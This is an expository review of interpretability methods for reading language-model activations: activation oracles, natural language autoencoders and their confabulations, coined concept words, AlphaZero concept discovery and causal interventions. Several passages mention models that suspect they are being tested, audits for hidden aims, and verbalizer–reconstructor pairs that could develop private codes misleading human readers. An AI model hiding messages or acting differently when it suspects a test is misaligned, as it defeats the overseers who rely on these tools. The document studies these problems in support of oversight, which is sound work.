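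These examples are impressive, but they are selected, and there is no figure for how often the phrases are right. The most visible error is a phrase that is only a guess at upcoming text, which a reader could mistake for a thought. The method also takes a lot of compute. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* puts the preparation at 2,000 to 4,000 A100-hours for a single layer. Outsiders can try the method on an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, with *Oracle Lens*, which gives "Statue of Liberty" and an unspoken "Adam Smith" as sample readouts. *Oracle Lens (AO)* documents one version's training, which took 600 steps of reinforcement learning against a frozen reconstructor.

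### Asking questions about an activation

Investigators often have a specific question, such as whether the model represents the user as lying. Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, use the model itself to answer such questions. They insert an activation into a new prompt in place of a token and prompt the model to describe it, much as Kaplan and colleagues did when they prompted Llama to repeat a word. This takes no training and can give multi-token answers. However, later work found that familiar word associations can override what the activation contains, so a model with "black" in its prompt may write "hole" regardless of the activation.

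Training a model to answer questions about activations helps considerably. Pan and colleagues, who called this task LatentQA, generated conversations from instructions, such as one to build a paradox about quantum mechanics. Because they knew the instructions, they could write questions about the conversations with known answers, then train a model to answer them from the activations. Activation oracles, introduced in 2025, extend this training to a broader mix of tasks. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the oracle as a lightly fine-tuned copy of the model under study that receives a question along with one activation for each token of the original text, inserted at placeholder positions.

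The training data has about a million examples. Around 60% ask the oracle to predict the text surrounding an activation, a third are yes-or-no classifications, and about 6% are questions about hidden instructions. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* reports these figures. It replaces the usual fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, which trains about 175 million numbers, with a trained vector added at each of two points in every layer, only about 295,000 numbers in total. The oracle still did surprisingly well. If the result holds up, the model can already read its own activations fairly well, and training mainly prompts it to do so.

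*Current activation oracles are hard to use* shows that oracles can be sensitive. When researchers added a weak "pirate" direction to a model's activations, the oracle detected it before the generated text showed any change. A language model that read the same text did not detect it, so the oracle can't have been working only from the words. But an added direction is an unusually clean signal, and a model's own suspicions may be much harder to read.

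In ordinary use, the answers are less reliable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) lists vagueness and hallucination as the main faults, along with an evaluation problem it calls text inversion. An oracle can recover much of the original text from the activations and base its answer on that text. If it answers that a user seems angry, it may have inferred this from the recovered words, even if the model under study never did. A good score on questions about the text therefore doesn't show that the oracle can report the model's own inferences.

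The researchers trained on text the model generated itself, improved the conversation data, changed how the activations enter the oracle and fed in more layers. These changes made the oracle much more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable. A post on the same work, *Building better activation oracles*, reports that performance was best at 62% of the model's depth and improved further with five neighbouring layers.

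The question can also cause errors. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained question-answering decoders on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewording raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one decoder made up a story about users choosing a memorable brand name. A question such as "Does the model suspect a test?" suggests an answer, and a decoder that lacks information can elaborate on it. According to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, a concept can be present in an activation even if the oracle cannot put it into words, so a "no" is also weak evidence that the concept is absent.

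One way to limit invention is to make the decoder a fixed linear map, which can't generate a made-up story. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe*, de Senneville, Bou and colleagues (2026) ask a vision-language model a question, such as which word best describes an object's colour, and approximate its answer with a Jacobian computed for that question. Estimated from 16 images, this probe picked the right colour out of four 72.5% of the time, compared with 55.0% for an ordinary trained probe. However, each answer is a single token, so the method can't express a non-lexical concept.

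### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, writes a free description without any question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built it from two models. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* and writes a description *z* of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only *z* and tries to rebuild *h*. Both start as copies of the model under study, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer the activation comes from. Training minimises the squared error, averaged over many activations:

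L = E ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

AR(*z*) is the rebuilt activation, and all activations are rescaled to length 1. This setup resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph in place of the list of features. Researchers report its quality as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Always guessing the average activation *h̄* gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

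An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They then train the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the guesses. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

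The rest of training uses no guesses from Claude. The verbalizer writes several descriptions *z* of each activation *h*, and each description receives the reward −‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖², where AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild *h* from *z*. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with higher rewards more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. At the same step, the reconstructor learns to rebuild the activations from the new descriptions. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

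Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions also become more informative, using five tasks where they could expect the activation to contain a known fact, such as a user's occupation. They measured how well one could answer from the description alone. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they tested, though sometimes only a little. On classification, the Opus 4.6 NLA went from 83% to 86%. A model that read the original text would also do well on these tasks, so the results show that the descriptions carry information, but not that they reveal anything beyond the text.

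The best argument for NLAs comes from cases where researchers didn't know what to look for. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA descriptions mentioned the eventual language well before the model used it, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. Anthropic has also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness and to audit a model with a hidden aim.

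All this takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript takes about 5 million tokens of output, so in practice investigators describe only a few passages.

### Informative text with false claims

NLA descriptions contain many false statements, which researchers call confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. In the Opus 4.6 NLA, 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details.

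NLAs for open models do worse. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model split the descriptions into single claims and check each against the text. For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. When a sentence gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one of the team's own Qwen NLAs offered three invented names.

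Yet the same descriptions can distinguish one activation from others even when most of their claims are unsupported. Given only a description and ten possible continuations of the text, a judge model picked the right continuation 97% to 99% of the time. For the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, the judge scored 98.0% although 92.6% of the claims had no support.

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that the training objective, reconstruction, tests whether a text contains enough information to identify the activation, but not whether the text describes it correctly. Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a very similar method, had already observed this difference. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), descriptions from Chalnev's decoder identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the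 time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

Michael Zhang and Alex Turner tested this directly in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026). They trained two NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B. One had the usual warm start, and for the other's warm start they told Claude to write statements that were related to the text but false. After reinforcement learning, the normal NLA had an FVE of 0.70. The other had an FVE of 0.68, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible, so a high FVE can't be evidence that a description is true.

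Even the normal NLA's share of plausible claims fell from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. Lek and colleagues likewise found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved in all three open models they trained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, however, had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant in their Claude NLAs. Larger models may be less prone to the decline, but there isn't enough evidence to say.

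Training removes some additions. When Zhang and Turner added "I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every warm-start description, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it used up space without helping the reconstructor. A false detail that varies with the text does help the reconstructor, so training creates no pressure to remove it.

Descriptions usually end with a paragraph about the last token. Removing that paragraph ruins the reconstruction, while removing the others has little effect. An NLA trained on that paragraph alone reached an FVE of 0.67. Training may therefore do little to ensure accuracy in the parts an investigator most wants to read, which describe what the model makes of the situation.

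Lek and colleagues identify a further weakness in the objective. Among activations of length 1 that are compatible with a description *z*, let μ(*z*) be the average. The lowest expected error that any reconstructor can achieve is then

2 − 2‖μ(*z*)‖

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out half the possibilities, but the average of left and right is zero, so the error is still 2, the same as with no description.

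Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and has the reconstructor remove it using the description. "Horizontal" is now useful because, if the original activation could have pointed right or up, the description rules out up. In Gemma-3-12B, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 77.8% with the standard method to 60.8%, with no loss of usefulness. The share was still above 70% for Qwen and Apertus, another open model.

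These percentages need careful reading because the judge compares each claim with the text, so it would count a correct report of something the model inferred as unsupported if the text doesn't imply it. For example, if an NLA wrote that the model suspects a test, the judge could count the claim as a confabulation even if it were true. Judging by the published examples, few of the errors seem to be of this kind, but the method is least informative about claims of unstated inferences, which safety researchers care about most.

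### Private codes and other checks

Because the verbalizer and reconstructor learn together, they could also develop a private code. For example, the verbalizer could write "Tuesday" whenever a text is about chemistry and "Wednesday" whenever it is about law. The reconstructor would learn the convention, both models would do well, and a human reader would be misled. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a cruder version of this in early runs without a warm start: the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising.

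They tested the finished NLAs by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. These changes should break a code that depends on exact wording or order. The FVE dropped only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training, which is good evidence against such codes. But the "Tuesday" code would survive all three changes, since "mardi" means the same thing. Zhang and Turner's deliberately misled NLA shows that the problem is realistic, and they suggest that its false statements may carry information in this way.

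Another check tested single claims by deleting them from a description and measuring the change in the reconstructor's error. Deleting a true claim raised the error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim raised it more when the claim was related to the text. These differences held only on average and were too noisy to judge an individual claim. The check also measures how useful a claim is to the reconstructor, and a false claim that encodes information for it would be useful too.

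Repetition is a better guide to whether a claim is true. Claims that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more often true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading for recurring themes and giving little weight to specifics. But the verbalizer may repeat the same mistake across neighbouring tokens, because their activations are similar. The researchers had also checked the link between repetition and truth only on claims about the text, where they could look up the answer.

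They also compared the descriptions with sparse autoencoder features and generally found strong agreement. The comparison is useful because the two methods fail in different ways. But features tend to be broader than the descriptions' claims, so they may support "deception" without indicating who is deceiving whom.

None of these checks rules out that the verbalizer draws its own conclusions. It is a full language model, so when given an activation that represents "suspicious email", it might add that the model being studied suspects a test, simply because that is plausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this is less likely than when asking the model a follow-up question, since the verbalizer sees one activation and not the whole conversation. That seems right, but one activation can hold a lot of context. Mechanical methods such as linear probes are much less able to add conclusions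 of their own.

The oracle lens was designed partly to guard against private codes. Gurnee and colleagues argue that its frozen reconstructor makes confabulation less likely. An NLA's reconstructor can adapt to whatever the verbalizer writes, but the oracle lens uses fixed directions that the oracle can't change. The direction for "Tuesday", for example, was learned from passages where the model was about to say "Tuesday". The oracle is rewarded for writing "Tuesday" only if that direction helps rebuild the activation. The directions must also be combined linearly, which leaves little room for hidden conventions between phrases.

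This is a strong argument against the "Tuesday" code, but other errors are still possible. "Norway" and "Sweden" probably have similar directions, so the wrong one may earn nearly the full reward. The reconstructor is also a trained model and makes mistakes on unusual phrases, which reinforcement learning is good at finding. The researchers say only that they "suspect" a lower risk, and they have not published a rate of false phrases to compare with the rate for NLAs. The lower reconstruction accuracy also matters, because a true thought that the templates cannot express will be missing.

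A stricter test needs activations whose content is known in advance. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) builds two artificial settings, a story and a marketplace, by filling the gaps in fixed text templates, so researchers know which details the model has read at each position. If a description states a detail that the model hasn't read yet, the verbalizer must have guessed it. This works for names, places and prices, but it would be harder for a suspicion or a plan, because a template doesn't determine what the model concludes from the text.

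## Giving a concept a new word or teaching it by examples

Even methods that describe an activation in a whole paragraph use existing words. If a model's concept matches none of them, the description may be long, or it may make the concept sound more familiar than it is. Researchers have tried to avoid this either by adding a new word to the model's vocabulary or by teaching people the concept through examples, without naming it.

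### The argument for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and models divide the world into concepts differently. Each has concepts the other lacks, and even the concepts they seem to share probably differ in detail. Understanding a model is therefore partly a communication problem, and people usually solve such problems by coining words, such as "doomscroll".

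With a new word, people can refer briefly to a concept before they fully understand it, and they can combine the word with others. A new word may also guard against confirmation bias. OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". That name can lead readers to assume that the unit tracks exactly what people mean by sentiment. A label such as "sentiment_M", with M for machine, would remind them to check.

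Some evidence for the premise comes from chess. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues studied a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They interpret the drop as a drift towards alien representations. The deeper layers might instead discard or re-encode information the model has already used, as language models seem to do with the pieces of a name.

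Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely concede that existing words are enough, since one can always describe a concept at greater length, but they argue that long descriptions are a poor way to communicate. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This is a good argument that new words are convenient, but it doesn't support the stronger claim in the paper's title. If a long description exists, people can understand the concept with their existing vocabulary, however awkwardly. Coining a word also doesn't solve the harder problem of finding the right description.

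The authors also disagree with the objection that the gap will close by itself as models improve. They think it will widen, because a model that outperforms people must contain knowledge that people lack.

### How to train a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into a method and tested it on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open chat model from Google. They first add a token to the vocabulary and copy its embedding (the list of numbers the model receives as input for a token) from an unrelated word, such as "single". They then freeze the rest of the model.

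The training data consists of ordinary questions followed by a request that contains the new token, such as "Give me a ~concept answer." Each question comes with one answer that shows the concept and one that the model would normally give. Training adjusts only the new embedding, to minimise this loss:

L = −log σ(β(r⁺ − r⁻)) − log σ(β r⁺)

Here r⁺ is how much the log-probability of the answer with the concept has risen compared with the original model, and r⁻ is the same for the ordinary answer. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The first term rewards increasing the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. That gap can grow even if both answers become less likely, so the second term rewards raising the probability of the answer with the concept.

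Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. The method also trains few parameters, only 4,096 for the open model Mistral 7B.

In this version the model can read the new word but cannot write it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) also train a row of the output matrix and teach the model to name and recognise the trait the word stands for. *Concept Tokens* (2026) describes training a token for hallucination only on texts that define the concept. The model hallucinated more when a prompt asserted the token and less when a prompt negated it.

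### How well the words work

Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven simple concepts, using 700 questions with three answers each, and tested them on 100 other questions. They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training answers each word closed:

gap closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (training score − normal score)

For example, Gemma's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the single-sentence training answers averaged 1.2, so a word that brought the average down to 1.2 would score 100%. The researchers also asked the model to explain each word, then used its explanations and synonyms in place of the word.

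| Concept | New word | Long explanation | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words work well, except for long answers. The researchers also trained words for five more specific themes, such as references to islands or to payments. For four of these themes, the model's answers scored about as well with the new word as with a prompt that described the theme outright.

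The new tokens behave less like ordinary words than you would expect from these scores. Their embeddings tended to grow unusually large, and a word trained with a single phrasing worked less well in others. Across five of the concepts, the average score fell from 101% with the original phrasing to 75% with several alternatives. Training on sixteen phrasings, with a penalty on large embeddings, raised the average to 105%.

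All of these concepts are easy to state in English, which raises the question of what a new word adds to a plain instruction. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compares the two on Mistral 7B. The new word for answers under 50 words closed 95.5% of the gap, and a plain instruction closed 94.8%. For answers aimed at schoolchildren, the new word closed 69.2% and the instruction 85.7%. Using both new words together lowered the score for child-friendliness to 23.4%, which is disappointing for a method meant to let people combine concepts.

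Another option is to show the model examples in the prompt. With ten examples, Gemma closed only 46% of the gap, but the larger Gemini-2.5-Flash closed 96%. A capable model may therefore need no training to learn a simple concept.

### Asking the model what the word means

Because the model treats the new token as a word, one can ask the model to define it, even though the training data contained no definition. Hewitt and colleagues call this self-verbalization. For a word trained on wrong answers, Gemma's definition was that such responses show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". Since a model can make up a definition, the researchers check it by replacing the word with the definition and measuring whether the model behaves the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

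The best-known result came from a new word trained on single-sentence answers. When asked for ten synonyms, Gemma's response defined it as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" in the list. The researchers thought this was a failure until they asked for "a lack answer", which shortened Gemma's answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe became "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." In Gemini-2.5-Flash, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such terms machine-only synonyms because models respond to them as they do to the new word, though people see no connection between the two. According to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a post about the work, "lack" reproduces the new word's terse tone better than an explicit request for a single sentence does.

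It is less clear that "lack" has a special meaning for these models. In the same paper's results for other suggested synonyms, asking for "a text answer" cut Gemma's average to 17.7 sentences, almost as much as "lack" did, while "a record answer" left it at 42.8. An odd request may sometimes be enough to make the model brief. Testing many random nouns in the same position would show how unusual "lack" is.

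Many of the other synonyms seem to come from the existing word whose embedding the researchers started with. The new word for frequent use of "like" began as "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for wrong answers also began as "single", and its synonyms were "small", "tiny", "little" and "mini". The word for short answers began as "accurate", which Gemma listed as a synonym along with "exact" and "precise". Asking for "an accurate answer" closed 27% of the gap, so the starting word already accounted for part of the synonyms' apparent success. A simple check would be to train each new word several times from different starting words and trust only the explanations that recur.

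The long explanations did much better, but Gemma had help writing them. It answered twelve questions about each word, and Gemini-2.5-Flash condensed the answers into one instruction. Those answers often showed the behaviour as well as describing it. When asked about the word for using "like", Gemma filled its replies with "like". The researchers suspect that Gemini picked up on this, which would make such explanations partly Gemini's observation of Gemma's behaviour.

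An explanation can also pass the plug-in test and still be wrong about the concept. The training answers for the "wrong" word were meant to contain factual errors or other serious flaws, but the condensed explanation was an instruction to reply with a randomly chosen word or a string of random characters. It scored 127%, higher than the word itself, because the judge rated only how wrong the answers were. The test shows that a description produces the measured effect, which many different descriptions could do.

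Sometimes the model invents words of its own. Park and colleagues found that Mistral described its child-friendly answers as "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". The researchers suspect these words were failed attempts to produce the new token, which the model had never been trained to write, rather than names for alien concepts.

### A word for the data, or for the model's concept

Even a perfect score doesn't show that the model had the concept before training. Training adjusts the new embedding to make a certain kind of answer more likely, regardless of how the model produces that answer. The new word may produce these answers by activating a single representation of flattery that the model already had, or several unrelated ones, such as one for enthusiasm and one for addressing the user directly.

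The method therefore works in the opposite direction from a lens or a sparse autoencoder, which starts with an activation and looks for its meaning. To name a concept found inside a model, an investigator would have to collect answers the model wrote while that concept was active and train a word on them. The word would capture everything those answers had in common. For example, if a model answers cautiously whenever it suspects it is being tested, a word trained on these answers might mean only "cautious". The investigator could check this by comparing the activations the word produces with the direction originally found. *Concept Tokens* suggests a related study that would use sparse autoencoders to see which features a new word changes.

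Two experiments came closer to a concept of the model's own, because a model selected the examples. In the position paper, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word on the contrast between the best and the worst. Gemma gave its replies to requests for "extremely good_M" answers an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_M". The replies to the negated request included refusals, which Gemma often gives its lowest ratings, and this offers a small clue to what the model rates as good.

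In the other experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word for answers that are more probable than a reference answer under a stronger Gemini model. Few people could describe such answers. Gemma produced them 67% of the time with the new word, but only 28% with five examples in the prompt. This is the best evidence that a trained word can convey a concept that is hard to describe in English. But the concept is defined by a score, and nothing links it to a particular representation inside either model.

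### Finding new chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) began with a model's activations and taught the concepts they found there without using words. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) had already shown that many human chess concepts can be predicted from its activations, although it had never seen a human game. Schut's team instead looked for concepts that people don't have.

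They looked for directions that explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another. At each position, its search compares many possible continuations. Let z_t⁺ be the activation after *t* moves of the line it chooses, and z_t⁻ the activation at the same point in a weaker line. The concept direction *v* solves

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · z_t⁺ ≥ *v* · z_t⁻ for every *t*

The quantity ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, and minimising it leaves most of them at zero. The inequality needs a margin, since otherwise *v* = 0 would satisfy it. Suppose the margin is 1 and the activations are (3, 1) then (4, 2) in the chosen line, and (1, 1) then (1, 3) in the weaker one. The solution is *v* = (0.5, 0), whose second entry is zero because the first coordinate is enough to separate the two lines. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

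To find advanced concepts, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. They then tested whether each concept could be taught. They collected other positions that satisfied the concept's constraints, which they call prototypes. As the student, they chose an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the final version's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. A concept counted as useful if training on its prototypes improved the student's play more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

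The novelty filter compared how well one could rebuild *v* from the main directions of variation in human games and in AlphaZero's games:

novelty = (error using *k* human directions) − (error using *k* AlphaZero directions)

A concept passed only if this was positive for every *k* they tried. The filter removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would survive both stages. The filter is reasonable, but passing it doesn't prove that a concept is new. The directions came from AlphaZero's own games, which favours a positive score, and an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to play could also pass.

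### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each received puzzles for three or four concepts and tried to find the best move. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated to e3. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. Without that weakness, White would be lost. The same concept also covers a position with a quite different plan, and the researchers admit they can't say exactly what the two have in common. Even so, the player who studied the concept went from solving none of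 four puzzles to solving two of four.

All four players improved, from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together, they solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

These numbers are small, and the paper overstates their precision. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose for 8 concepts, stayed level for 3 and fell for 2, with a net gain of 11 puzzles, so the standard error must be at least 0.32. If each of the ten scores that changed had been equally likely to rise or fall, 8 or more would have risen about 5% of the time. The players also studied different concepts, so no result was repeated with a second person.

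A larger study would still need a control group. The researchers compared the student network's progress with training on random positions, but no grandmaster studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles, so the players may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think it less likely with players who routinely search for non-obvious ideas. There is less doubt that people can learn from superhuman programs in general. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites research showing that human Go players improved after such programs introduced unconventional moves. We still don't know whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts that the researchers extracted.

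The design could carry over to language models. An investigator could show people texts in which an unnamed direction is strongly active and texts in which it is not, then ask them to sort new ones. A control group would train on texts grouped by a different direction. If the first group sorted the new texts more accurately, its members would have learned something specific about the concept, even if none of them could say what it was.

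## Testing whether the model uses the concept

A concept may have no effect on what a model does, even if people can learn to recognise it from examples and a probe can detect it reliably. This is the case for the time of day on Llama-3.1-8B's weekday circle. To find out whether a model uses a concept, researchers change the activation while the model is running and check whether its behaviour changes in the way they would expect from that concept.

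### Three ways to change an activation

The simplest intervention is steering, which adds a multiple of the concept direction *v* to the activation *h*:

*h* → *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model away from the concept. Ablation removes whatever the activation contains along the direction. If *v* has length 1, the formula is

*h* → *h* − (*v · h*)*v*

A coordinate swap exchanges one concept for another. Let *s* be the direction of the concept the model currently represents and *t* the direction of its replacement. The researcher makes them the two columns of a matrix V and computes

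*c* = V⁺*h*

*h* → *h* + V(σ(*c*) − *c*)

V⁺, the pseudoinverse of V, gives the amounts of *s* and *t* whose sum is closest to *h*, and σ swaps the two amounts. The part of *h* perpendicular to both directions stays the same.

Suppose the spider direction is (1, 0, 0) and the ant direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), so they overlap. An activation with 5 units of spider, 1 unit of ant and 3 units of something unrelated is (5.6, 0.8, 3). Its dot product with the ant direction is 4, mostly because of the overlap, but the pseudoinverse recovers the correct amounts, 5 and 1. Swapping these amounts gives (4, 4, 3), which has 1 unit of spider and 5 of ant.

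Steering towards ant with α = 4 gives (8, 4, 3), which has 5 units each of spider and ant. Ablating spider gives (0, 0.8, 3). The dot product of this vector with the ant direction is 0.64, compared with 1 for 1 unit of ant alone. Ablating a concept therefore also weakens related concepts.

Steering can show that a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, and ablation can show that the model needs that direction to produce it. Swapping one concept for another tests a more specific prediction, that the model will give the answer that follows from the new concept. Merely damaging the model would rarely produce that answer.

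### From spider to ant

In the spider example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider coordinate with the ant coordinate at every token position, which changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 legs to 6. They inserted only the concept of an ant, and the model's later layers supplied the number of legs.

The test was repeated on 50 two-hop prompts, which require one unstated intermediate step, with each replacement chosen at random from the same category. The answer implied by the replacement became the model's top output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded much less often on all three models.

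The spider direction might contain a little of the answer, 8, because the two often occur together. To check, the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swapping the intermediate concept typically took effect about 17% earlier in the network, so the model seems to use the spider concept before it has computed the number.

On the arithmetic problem "(4+17)*2+7=", Sonnet 4.5 computes 21, then 42, then 49. When the researchers replaced 42 with 63, the top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced 21 with 63, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. The answer depended on which step 63 replaced, so inserting 63 can't have simply supplied a ready-made answer. The lens also showed the word *doubled*, and replacing it with *tripled* changed the answer to 70, or 21 × 3 + 7, so a direction can represent an operation as well as a value.

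The evidence from other models is weaker because the Qwen replication in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gave ambiguous results for multi-step facts.

### Controls

Pushing a model's activations far enough in almost any direction will change what it writes. Researchers therefore repeat the intervention with an equally large push in a random direction. This is a fairly weak control, because models respond more strongly to some directions than to others. In parts of Claude's middle layers, the next MLP amplified J-lens directions about ten times as much as random ones. So two pushes of equal size can have very different effects for reasons unrelated to the concept being tested.

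A stricter control uses the direction of a similar concept. Gurnee and colleagues used this control in an experiment with sentences that imply a concept, such as one about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country described or a different one. Ablating the *France* direction in the early part of the middle layers left the model able to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Pushing equally hard against a different concept from the same category had a clearly smaller effect. The model apparently uses the early representation to avoid saying the word.

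In the later middle layers, the same ablation made "France" less likely under both instructions. One direction can therefore have different functions at different depths. An investigator who had tested only naming in the early layers would have missed the first function.

Intervening at different layers is also a useful control when researchers can predict where the concept matters. For the longer arithmetic prompt on Opus 4.5, the researchers changed one intermediate result at a time, at a single layer, using differences between average activations. Each change reversed the model's preference for the correct answer only around the depth where that number had first reached the top of the J-lens readout. General damage to the model is unlikely to produce this pattern.

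Finally, the output has to remain coherent. In one experiment, researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position in some of the middle layers while Claude described its stream of consciousness. The descriptions became detached and mechanical, whereas other perturbations of the same size left them nearly unchanged. To check for a general loss of writing ability, they had the model write stories under the same ablation, and the graded quality fell only slightly. Haiku 4.5 became incoherent before its descriptions changed in this way, so the experiment is inconclusive for that model.

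### Splitting a concept's direction in two

The swaps show that J-lens directions can change an answer, but the model might also represent the same concept outside the J-space and use that representation just as much. To compare the two representations, Gurnee and colleagues derived concept directions without the J-lens and split each into a J-space part and a remainder.

For the first test, the researchers recorded the activation just before Claude answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They approximated the result with 16 J-lens directions and kept the remainder separately. They then asked Claude to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. They tried to replace that item with a different one using either the approximation or the remainder, scaled to the same size.

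For the second test, they used 90 two-hop prompts. They computed each direction from other prompts that implied the same intermediate concept through different clues, and used 25 J-lens directions for the J-space part.

| | Naming an item | Two-step inference |
|---|---|---|
| J-space part's share of the variance | 6–7% | 10–15% |
| Successful swaps, J-space part | 59% | 61% |
| Successful swaps, remainder | 5% | 28% |
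| Successful swaps, remainder with J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |
| Successful swaps, plain J-lens directions | 88% | 60% |

In the first test, a swap counted as successful if the new item reached the model's top five outputs. In the second, the implied answer had to come first. For the fourth row, the researchers kept the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values while swapping the remainder. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that swapping the remainder had worked mostly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space.

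The naming test favours J-lens directions because the model has to say a word, and the J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the words a model says. Two-step inference is a fairer test because the intermediate concept never appears in the output, and the remainder did much better on it.

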